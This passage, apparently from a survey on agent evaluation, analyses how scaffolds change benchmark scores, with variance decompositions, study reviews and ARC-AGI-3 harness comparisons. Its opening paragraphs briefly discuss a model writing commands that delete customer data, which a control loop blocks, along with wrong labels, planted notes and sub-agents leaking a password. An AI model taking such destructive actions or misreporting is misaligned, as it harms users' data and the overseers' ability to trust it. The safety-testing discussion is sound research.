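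A safe system doesn't imply a safe model either. If a model often writes commands that would delete customer data and the control loop rejects all of them, the system is safe in this respect, but the same model could do serious damage in a product without that check. The stricter labeling rule is a milder case. It eliminated most of Mythos Preview's wrong labels, but the model may still have the disposition that produced them.

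A more limited inference from model to system is valid. If the model's chance of writing a harmful output is at most $\epsilon$ in every context that the scaffold can build, then the chance of at least one harmful output in $n$ calls is at most $n\epsilon$. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per call, a run of 100 calls has at most a 1% chance of containing one. With the 2% chance of exempting the demo account, the limit for 100 calls is 200%, which is useless to the developer because a probability can't exceed 100%.

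The condition is hard to meet. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in each of the lab and fraud scenarios, and by the method they use for their error bars, zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. A developer also has to consider every context, including those that contain planted notes or another model's mistakes. Even then, the limit covers only harm that a single output can cause. If one sub-agent copies a password into a file and another publishes the folder containing that file, a tester who examines each output alone may see no harm in either.

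## What a benchmark score measures: model, scaffold or the pair

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results, and a leaderboard usually lists the scores by model. But a score also depends on the scaffold. For example, a model that repairs 60 of 100 repositories with login bugs in one scaffold might repair only 40 in another.

Zhang and colleagues note that people use such a score to compare models, track progress on a benchmark and choose a system to deploy. They consider only the last use well defined, because the tester measured a whole system. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* also treats performance as a property of the model and scaffold together. The 60 describes the agent under the system boundary. Under the model boundary, it describes the agent in one environment, so the tester needs results from other environments before saying much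 about the model.

### Splitting the differences into three parts

Suppose the tester runs two models, A and B, in two scaffolds on the same 100 repositories.

| | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Scaffold's average | 45 | 57 | 51 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean of 51. The four scores are 11 below, 9 above, 1 below and 3 above, so the variance is (121 + 81 + 1 + 9)/4 = 53.

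The two models' averages are each 1 point from 51, so the model part of the variance is 1. The two scaffolds' averages are each 6 points from 51, so the scaffold part is 36. The remaining 16 is the interaction, which measures how far each pair's score departs from what its model and scaffold would give if their effects simply added up. Adding them up predicts 50 + 45 − 51 = 44 for model A in the first scaffold, but the pair scored 40. All four pairs miss their prediction by 4 points, and 4 squared is 16. In general, for model $m$ and scaffold $s$,

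$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = \operatorname{Var}_m(\bar B_{m\cdot}) + \operatorname{Var}_s(\bar B_{\cdot s}) + \operatorname{Var}(I), \qquad I_{ms} = B_{ms} - \bar B_{m\cdot} - \bar B_{\cdot s} + \bar B$$

where $B_{ms}$ is the pair's score, each bar is an average, and $I_{ms}$ is the pair's departure from the prediction.

B leads by 10 points in the first scaffold and A leads by 6 in the second, so the ranking reverses. With two models and two scaffolds, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction part is larger than the model part. The interaction can't be credited to the model or the scaffold alone, because "model A makes good use of the second scaffold" and "the second scaffold suits model A" describe the same 4 points.

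The shares depend on which models the tester includes. If a weak model that scores 10 and 14 replaces B, the scaffold part stays at 36 and the interaction at 16, but the model part rises from 1 to 361. The scaffolds' share of the variance falls from 68% to 9%, although they help as much as before.

### Scaffold gaps on public leaderboards

Zhang and colleagues defend what they call the binding constraint thesis, that on long tasks, the scores of leading models of similar ability often vary as much between scaffolds as between models, and sometimes much more. Their evidence includes public results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold, a span of 4.9 points. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. But this gain comes from one model in its maker's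 own scaffold. If the other five gained as much from a change of scaffold, the ranking of the six would stay the same.

They also report that adding a search sub-agent called WarpGrep raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They take this as evidence of interaction, but nearly equal gains suggest there was none. Such gains can reverse the order only if the two models started within about 0.1 points of each other, or if only one of them had the sub-agent.

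The largest gaps they cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in several scaffolds on nine benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-agent scaffold and 34% in the project's own generalist scaffold. With the same change, GPT-5 at its medium setting fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. SWE-agent was designed for finding and editing code, so some loss was to be expected.

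For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the model accounts for 121 of the variance, the scaffold for 289 and their interaction for 0, because Sonnet leads by 22 points in both scaffolds. A reader therefore learns little about Sonnet 4.5 from a score of 34% without knowing the scaffold, but a tester would have found the same ranking and the same gap with either one. A large scaffold effect makes scores from different scaffolds incomparable, but the ranking depends on the scaffold only if the model and scaffold interact.

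### A grid of similar models and very different scaffolds

Public results can't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in a controlled grid, running each pair twice. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history in the context and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold shortens the history, brings back relevant earlier steps and retries failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checks each step and can return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

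| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by at most 5. The model accounts for 0.6 (3%) of the total variance of 19.0, the scaffold for 16.7 (88%), and their interaction for 1.8 (9%).

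Zhang and colleagues report instead that variance between scaffolds is 7.80 times variance between models. They compute the variance across scaffolds for each model and average the results, which gives the scaffold part plus the interaction. They then do the same across models for each scaffold, which gives the model part plus the interaction. Removing the interaction from both variances raises the ratio to about 30, so on this grid separating the parts strengthens their case.

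The grid's design accounts for much of that result. Zhang and colleagues chose models nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, scoring from 44.6 to 45.4, and deliberately chose scaffolds that differed, including one with almost no safeguards. They therefore restrict the thesis to comparable models, and concede that a leaderboard used to judge comparability already mixes models with scaffolds.

Their count of ranking reversals is less secure. They find that the order of two models flips between two scaffolds in six of nine comparisons, but three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. The two runs of each pair also differed by at most one point, which is unusually close. A 2026 study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that ten runs of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified could differ by as much as 6 points.

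### Two studies with more models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question, and published the hypotheses before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, one model serves as planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out in a fresh context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder set of 86 questions.

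| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace's headline result is a gap of 28 points for Opus 4.7, but the table shows 14. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models ended 314 runs, all in the two planning scaffolds. The table counts those runs as wrong answers, which penalizes the planning scaffolds for a fault they didn't cause. Leaving the runs out gives 28 points, but may favor the planning scaffolds. The fault occurred when a model fetched a web page whose address had already dropped out of its context, so it probably ended long runs on difficult questions most often. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

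ReAct also had different tools, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the scaffold's structure with the effect of a web browser. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence of interaction between model and scaffold. When a single written plan replaced the three roles, Haiku 4.5's score fell by about 20 points and Gemini's rose by about 11. The leader also changed from GPT-5.5 to Gemini. Starace had turned off the models' extended reasoning, contrary to the registered method, so the gaps may differ in ordinary use.

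In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five newer models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks and added six tests of models in their makers' own scaffolds, 66 configurations in all. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in the OpenHands scaffold. GPT-6 Astra won in the other three, by 17.5 points in DeepSeek's scaffold, 30.2 in PI and 12.7 in openJiuwen.

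Records of the runs suggest how such differences arise. PI's shell has no time limit by default. In one PI run, Kimi K3 started an image-editing program that waited indefinitely for input, which stalled the run until its 40 minutes were up. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped the program after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the cause and completed the task, helped by the output the stuck program had already written. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI, so the missing default affected it less. A default time limit therefore helps one model more than another, and such differences make up the interaction.

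### How the shares change with the sample

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid of ten models and seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. The table shows the decomposition of the published scores from all four studies.

| Grid | Models × scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
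| GAIA, harder questions | 5 × 3 | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Harness-Bench, general tasks | 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 × 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, three best models | 3 × 4 | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| TUA-Bench, terminal tasks | 5 × 4 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

The model's share ranges from 3% to 89%, so there is no general answer to how much of a score is due to the model. Removing the two weakest models from the Terminal-Bench 4 grid reduces the model's share from 88% to 48%. In the Harness-Bench grid, much of the interaction comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored about 60 in five scaffolds but 25.9 and 34.3 in the other two. Removing that model reduces the interaction from 38% to 17%.

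The tasks matter too, since the rows for TUA-Bench and for Terminal-Bench 4 with five models differ greatly even though they come from the same models and scaffolds. The five models' averages ranged from 57 to 64 on TUA-Bench and from 7 to 54 on Terminal-Bench 4, so the model effect was smaller relative to the scaffold effect on TUA-Bench.

This helps reconcile Zhang and colleagues with studies that seem to contradict them. Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark, reported scores that spanned 4.9 points for one model in five scaffolds and 16.8 points for twelve models in one scaffold. Twelve models of varied ability will normally differ more than three chosen for being nearly tied. Neither result extends to a different choice of models.

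### Reruns as a yardstick

A language model's output varies between runs, so some of the difference between two scaffolds' scores is chance. With a single run of each model-scaffold pair, most of this variation appears as interaction in the decomposition. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the chance variation by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent and repeating many of the runs unchanged.

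Liu and Han found that, on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun of the same system changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Pass rates changed less, because gains and losses partly cancelled out. On 12 tasks, only one of two scaffolds solved the task in each of two runs. It was the same scaffold both times on 5 of these tasks and a different one on 7, about what chance would produce. When the same comparison was made between two models, it was the same model both times on 10 of 15 tasks. These counts are small, but they suggest that models have lasting strengths on particular tasks and scaffolds mostly do not.

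The disagreement rate between reruns helps estimate how much scores in other studies vary by chance. If two runs of the same system disagree on a share $f$ of $N$ tasks, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{f/2N}$. With 13% disagreement and the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, that is 3.2 points for one score and 4.5 for the difference between two. These figures are rough because the 13% comes from different tasks. Claude's lead of 7.9 points in OpenHands is less than two standard deviations, so another run might erase it. Its deficit of 30.2 points in PI is nearly seven standard deviations. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and say that they did not measure variation between runs. Their results are strong evidence that Claude's standing depends on the scaffold, and weaker evidence that Claude is better than GPT-6 Astra in any of the four scaffolds.

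Liu and Han found scaffold effects larger than chance, but only for particular pairs of model and scaffold. On an easier set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode doesn't resume a reply cut off by the length limit. This ended 34 of its runs, and 33 of those failed. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Averaged over all seven models on those tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 1.5 points of one another.

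Zhang and colleagues compared a scaffold without retries or checks to one with both, whereas Liu and Han compared three finished products. Developers had probably already fixed the most damaging faults in those products, so the choice of scaffold had less effect on the scores. Testing a model with a stripped-down scaffold shows how much retries and checks help it, but not whether a user should switch from one product to another.

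A scaffold can also change how much a task costs, which the pass rate does not measure. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, too small a difference to rule out chance, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94.

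### Whether better models depend less on the scaffold

If scaffolds mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, their effect should shrink as models improve, and scores would increasingly measure the model. Yao and colleagues found some support for this. Stronger models' average scores tended to vary less across the seven scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's overall score and this variation.

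The pattern was weaker for complete success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and varied little across scaffolds (standard deviation 1.93 points). But the share of tasks on which it met every requirement differed by 9.12 points between its best and worst scaffolds. An average that gives partial credit can hide differences that matter to users who need the whole task done.

Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, then rejected the prediction. Without the runs that the connection fault ended, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier GAIA questions shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions it did not follow this pattern, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points.

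Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, studied models small enough to run on a laptop. A version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 2 billion weights scored 0.821 out of 1 in their own scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three others. The small models often stopped early. In the other scaffolds, 53 of this model's 54 runs ended within two minutes, although they had at least 90. Wang and Huang designed both their scaffold and the 18 tasks, and the other scaffolds were made for larger models, so the gap probably overstates what a typical good scaffold would add.

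A scaffold may matter most when a task is difficult for the model but still within its reach, which would explain most of these results. Opus 4.7 could answer most of the easier GAIA questions in any scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved only 3% to 10% of tasks, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 5 solved 30% to 57%. If so, better models would depend less on scaffolds for today's tasks. But the scaffold's share of scores on new benchmarks might not shrink, because benchmark designers keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones.

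### One scaffold for every model

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of fair comparison between models, and both require the tester to disclose the scaffold. In a fixed-scaffold test, every model runs in the same scaffold. In a crossed test, every model runs in every scaffold, and the tester reports how much each source contributes to the variance in scores.

Testing models in one fixed scaffold takes little work and gives an unambiguous ranking, but only for that scaffold. In the opening example, B is better in the first scaffold and A is better in the second, so testers who fixed different scaffolds would report opposite rankings, each correct for the scaffold used.

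Even a very simple scaffold reflects design choices, including which features to leave out. Epoch AI, a research group that monitors benchmarks, has recommended one such scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models. mini-SWE-agent does not shorten the context, and in one of Liu and Han's tests, 11 of its 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B ended because the history no longer fitted. The other two scaffolds lost at most one run that way. This made little difference to the scores in this test, since the other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too.

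Training can also give some models an advantage in the chosen scaffold. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. The adapter, the code that links a scaffold to a benchmark, also affects the score. In another study they cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who wants to hold the scaffold constant must therefore hold the adapter constant as well.

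A third possibility, common on public leaderboards, is to let each developer choose a scaffold. A model maker's own scaffold is not reliably the best choice for its model. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score. Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested the choices on others. This changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points compared with one shared scaffold, though it raised the rate of complete success by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. Using a shared scaffold makes little difference to average scores on tasks like theirs. If developers instead submit the best of many scores on the same tasks, some of the gain will be luck.

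### Every model in every scaffold

A crossed test, which runs each model in each scaffold, shows whether the models' ranking holds when the scaffold changes. Zhang and colleagues regard two models in two scaffolds as the smallest valid design. Larger designs quickly need many more runs. Zhang's grid took 1,800 runs and cost about $216, Li and colleagues scored 6,204 runs, and Yao and colleagues had 20,454 combinations of task, model and scaffold. Neither of the two larger studies reports the repeat runs needed to separate interaction between model and scaffold from chance.

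Some studies that combine models with scaffolds also leave out certain pairings by design. Li and colleagues ran Codex only with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code only with Claude Opus 5, so their results show how each model did in its maker's scaffold, but not whether the scaffold is good in general or only good for that model.

Even with a complete grid, a model's average depends on which scaffolds the tester included. In the opening example, A averages 50 and B averages 52. If the tester adds an exact copy of the second scaffold, A's average rises to 53.3 and B's to 52.7, so A now has the higher average even though the copy adds no information. Real scaffolds are rarely exact copies, but many share the same ideas. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard measure of how different two scaffolds are, so nobody can yet say which set of scaffolds would be representative.

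A grid of whole scaffolds doesn't show which component caused a difference either. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card", on which a developer would list the step limits, tools, error messages, context rules, checks and permissions behind a score. Another tester could then rebuild the scaffold and compare it with others. To measure the effect of one setting, the tester would have to change that setting alone and rerun the benchmark on enough tasks to detect the difference. By Liu and Han's figures, a comparison of two single runs on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times out of five, but on 45 tasks it detects a difference of 13 points only about half the time.

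## What help a test may allow, and where a failure is located

Even a complete description of a scaffold leaves open which parts of it a system may use in a test. In a school examination, pupils bring their own memories, and the rules determine whether they may also bring notes or a calculator. A language model's records are harder to divide into memory and notes. A benchmark's rules have to settle this, and in doing so they define what counts as part of the test-taker.

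### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, runs ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions described earlier. On 3 September 2026, it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps private. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both harnesses show the model the game and carry out the move it picks, but they differ in what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI designed both features for its own products and API.

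Keeping more of the past matters because of how ARC Prize computes the score. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score for one level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions that a good human player needed and $a$ is the number the system used. If the human baseline is 20 actions and the system needs 25, it scores 64%. If it forgets how a door works and spends 15 more actions finding out again, it scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning, retries and tool calls inside the system cost nothing, so the score treats everything up to the move itself as the player.

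ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changes the Standard score by up to 45 points and the Provider Adapter score by about 3. Part of this contrast comes from the scale, since scores close to 100% have little room to differ. The "none" row is odd because its score rises by 61.5 points, even though a model with reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably comes from a better record of earlier moves, but the table can't confirm this because ARC Prize changed both features together.

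### Which score is the fair one

ARC Prize regards the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so a gap between two models can't come from differences in their makers' context features. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Under its testing policy, it tries to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure, so that no one benefits from extra information or strategy.

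The comparison with people supports the Standard harness less well than it seems. The human players had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they were thinking a move earlier. The Standard harness gives the model a kind of scratch pad but discards its earlier thoughts. If private reasoning is part of the test-taker, the Standard harness removes something that every human player kept, and if it is an aid, the Provider Adapter gives the model extra help.

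*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while writing about a sixth as much text.

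OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher number, and it measured the gain on public games. Its argument is still reasonable for anyone who wants to know how the model will do in a product. The evidence is weaker for comparisons between companies, because each provider's adapter may change the context in different ways.

Mixing the two harnesses is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol, and explains in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, which "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The technology news site The Next Web repeated both figures, but later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Comparing both models in that harness reduces the gap from 92 points to 55. If Sol's score tripled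 in OpenAI's harness on the hidden games, as it did on the public ones, Sol would score between 20% and 25%, and Astra would lead by about 75 points.

### Help written for one kind of test

The Provider Adapter contains nothing about games, but other scaffolds contain game knowledge, and ARC Prize distinguishes two ways in which they can inflate a score. Task-specific overfitting occurs when a developer prepares the system using knowledge of the specific games in the test. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when a developer prepares the system for this type of game in general, for example by writing strategies into its instructions.

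To show the danger, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses for three public games and then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three it lists as targets, so the gain on the first seems to have carried over. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody can predict from a few games where such a harness will help.

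*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* distinguishes scaffolding that stays the same in every environment from scaffolding made for one family of environments, which allows a more careful test. Its author, Rodionov, connected one Codex-based system, without changing it, to ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. He then changed a single instruction to encourage the model to stop and report when it met difficulty. A small program then resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice about the task.

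This instruction raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 points across four combinations of model and reasoning setting. It raised the maze score in seven of eight comparisons and had small, mixed effects on Terminal-Bench. It also cost more, and the experiment can't show how much of the gains came from better use of information and how much from more computation.

A system with control code written for ARC-AGI-3 still scored higher, even though that code contained no extra rules or solutions. Rodionov moved one piece of that code into the general system. He made the controlling program issue the RESET command at the end of each lost game and told the model not to issue it. This change alone closed about 34% to 60% of the gap in scores. The model already had a description of when to use RESET but did not use it reliably. Under ARC Prize's rules, the change counts as domain-specific help,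 although it amounts to one convention that the model could read for itself.

More help doesn't always raise scores. Rodionov also gave the system seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. On GPT-5.5, both versions scored lower after the tutorials. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the tutorials helped at one reasoning setting and had small, mixed effects at the highest.

### Help in the form of text

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Harness as a Language*. Their system, JAZ, is a loop in which the model writes and runs code. In their "prompt-only" comparisons, developers may instruct the model but may not add hand-designed tools, a memory system or a file system. Any other tools must come with the benchmark or be written by the model.

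The StuLife benchmark simulates a college semester as 1,284 tasks in a row, far more than fit in one context. On the 207 tasks that required information from more than 50 tasks earlier, JAZ solved 70% with GPT-5.4 nano, while Letta, a system with a specialized memory, solved 62%. A version of JAZ in which the model's code couldn't reach the original request or the session history solved only 32%. On AppWorld, where systems improve themselves from task to task, JAZ scored 74% and a specialized system scored 70%.

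These results suggest that general access to the history can replace a purpose-built memory. But "only prompting" here includes code that intervenes during a run. When the context is nearly full, JAZ's code adds a message that tells the model to hand the remaining work to a sub-agent and gives a template for doing so. Other code sends the model back to work if it stops before attempting every task, as a Ralph loop does. ARC Prize, by contrast, gives every model the same few sentences of instructions and no strategy.

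| Rule set | Help it permits | Help it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | a shared prompt and the model's own visible notes | retained private reasoning, tools, strategies for the games |
| Provider Adapter | the provider's general context features | tools, strategies for the games |
| Environment-agnostic | any prompt, tool or control code that stays the same everywhere | control code for one environment |
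| Prompt-only | instructions, including detailed procedures | hand-designed tools, memory systems, the file system |

In the login example, the instruction to run the tests before finishing passes both the environment-agnostic and prompt-only rules. A developer's note that names the folder containing the login code would pass the prompt-only rule because it is text, but it would fail the environment-agnostic rule because it is useless in any other repository.

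### What remains for the model

A researcher can add help in layers instead of limiting it, and measure how much work is left for the model. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, did this with a version of Battleship. The player has 40 shots to find 14 ship squares on an 8-by-8 board and can ask up to 15 questions, but observations are wrong 10% of the time. Each system played 54 games.

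| System | Share of turns with a model call | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates ship positions, fires at the likeliest square | 0% | 50.0% |
| Also plans shots and questions by what they would reveal | 0% | 74.1% |
| Also revises its strategy by fixed rules | 0% | 55.6% |
| Also lets a small model revise the strategy when confidence is low | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 100% | 77.8% |

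The best of the four layered systems contains no language model, so under the model boundary it has no agent, even though it won 40 of 54 games. Jung and Son attribute most of the performance to the planning layer and call the model's contribution a small residual.

Their statistical support is slightly weaker than they report. They describe the 95% intervals for the first two systems as non-overlapping, but the intervals, 37.1 to 62.9 and 61.1 to 83.9, overlap slightly. Comparing 27 wins with 40 directly still gives a difference of about 2.6 standard errors, so planning probably did help. The fall from 74.1% to 55.6% doesn't show that revising a strategy is harmful, because the third system also followed a different policy for asking questions.

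A larger problem is the order in which the layers were added. Jung and Son added the model last, to a system that already played well, and they used a small model that runs locally. GPT-5 mini on its own won about as often as the planning code. A researcher who began with GPT-5 mini and then added the code might find that the code adds little, because how much a part seems to add depends on what was already there. Battleship also suits calculation unusually well, as Jung and Son acknowledge.

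### A plan before the work and a check after it

Customer service is harder to reduce to calculation. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studied simulated retail tasks such as refunds and order changes, and separated two kinds of help. One was a plan written in advance for the particular task. The comparison condition contained the same number of words, taken from the shop's policy and shuffled, so any difference had to come from the plan's content and not from the length of the context.

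Across 265 matched sets of results, the plans raised the success rate by 7.17 points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The gains were concentrated in complex tasks and differed between models, with almost none for Kimi. The success rate with the shuffled text was 1.89 points higher than with no added text, so there was no sign that the shuffled text did harm. Under ARC Prize's rules, such a plan would be task-specific help, because somebody had worked out the steps before the test began.

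The other kind of help was a verifier, another call to the same model that reads the last few messages and accepts or rejects the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The share of runs in which the system accepted a wrong result fell from 57.21% to 20.96%. The verifier runs after the work is over, so it can't correct a wrong result. If the system has already refunded the wrong order, rejecting the run doesn't reverse the refund.

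Whether the verifier improves the score therefore depends on what the tester counts. Of these 229 results, 92 (40%) were correct with or without the verifier, and at most 76 (33%) were both correct and accepted. A tester who grades the final state of the shop's database sees no change, one who grades released results sees a lower score, and one who counts the wrong results released sees a large improvement.

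Zhang, Xu and Chen combine these outcomes in a formula for the value of a component,

$$\text{value} = V\,\Delta P + L\,\Delta F - \Delta C$$

where $\Delta P$ is the gain in success rate, $\Delta F$ the reduction in wrong results accepted and $\Delta C$ the added computing cost. $V$ is what a success is worth, and $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong result. Suppose a plan adds 7 successes per 100 tasks and a verifier prevents 48 wrong acceptances per 100, and ignore the computing cost. If a success is worth $10, the plan is worth $0.70 per task, and the verifier is worth more than that once a wrong acceptance costs about $1.46. The formula flatters the verifier somewhat, because it counts a correct result as a success even when the verifier has withheld it, and somebody has to sort those cases out.

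### Runs that end badly

A wrong result can come from the model, the scaffold or the way they work together, and the first explanation may be wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists a failure called "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game", in which a model wins a level but can't use what the win should have taught it. OpenAI later found that much of the confusion its model Sol showed on the same benchmark came from a harness that deleted the model's thoughts, so a failure that sounds like a defect of the model may come partly from the harness. The finding concerns only Sol, so it doesn't rule out a defect in Opus 4.7.

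Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, designed an experiment to separate such cases. They paired each of four scaffolds (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) with each of four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). They also tested two fixed pairs, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness. The experiment had 52,168 runs across six benchmarks and some stress tests.

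Their first measure, the valid completion rate, is the share of runs that stop normally and leave a result the grading program can read, whether or not the answer is right. In the login example, a run that makes a bad repair and stops normally counts, while a run that makes a good repair and then hangs does not.

The second measure, fit, combines the two. Let $U$ be 1 for a valid completion and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the task score between 0 and 1. For one model in one scaffold, $J$ is the average of $U \times S$ over all runs. Fit is $J$ divided by the best $J$ any tested scaffold reached with that model, averaged over benchmarks and multiplied by 100. If a model repairs 60 of 100 login bugs but 6 of those runs hang afterward, $J$ is 0.54. If its best scaffold reaches 0.60, the fit is 90.

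Because each model is compared only with itself, a weak model can have a high fit. *When Agents Fail* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had the highest average fit across scaffolds. This means it lost the least when moved out of its best scaffold, not that it solved the most tasks. To rate a scaffold across several models, the researchers take the geometric mean of its fits, which penalizes a low fit with any one model. For example, fits of 90 and 40 have a geometric mean of 60, while their ordinary average is 65.

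The interaction residual applies the additive prediction from the previous section's variance decomposition to valid completion rates instead of scores. The rates below are invented.

| Valid completion rate | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Average | 90% | 80% | 85% |

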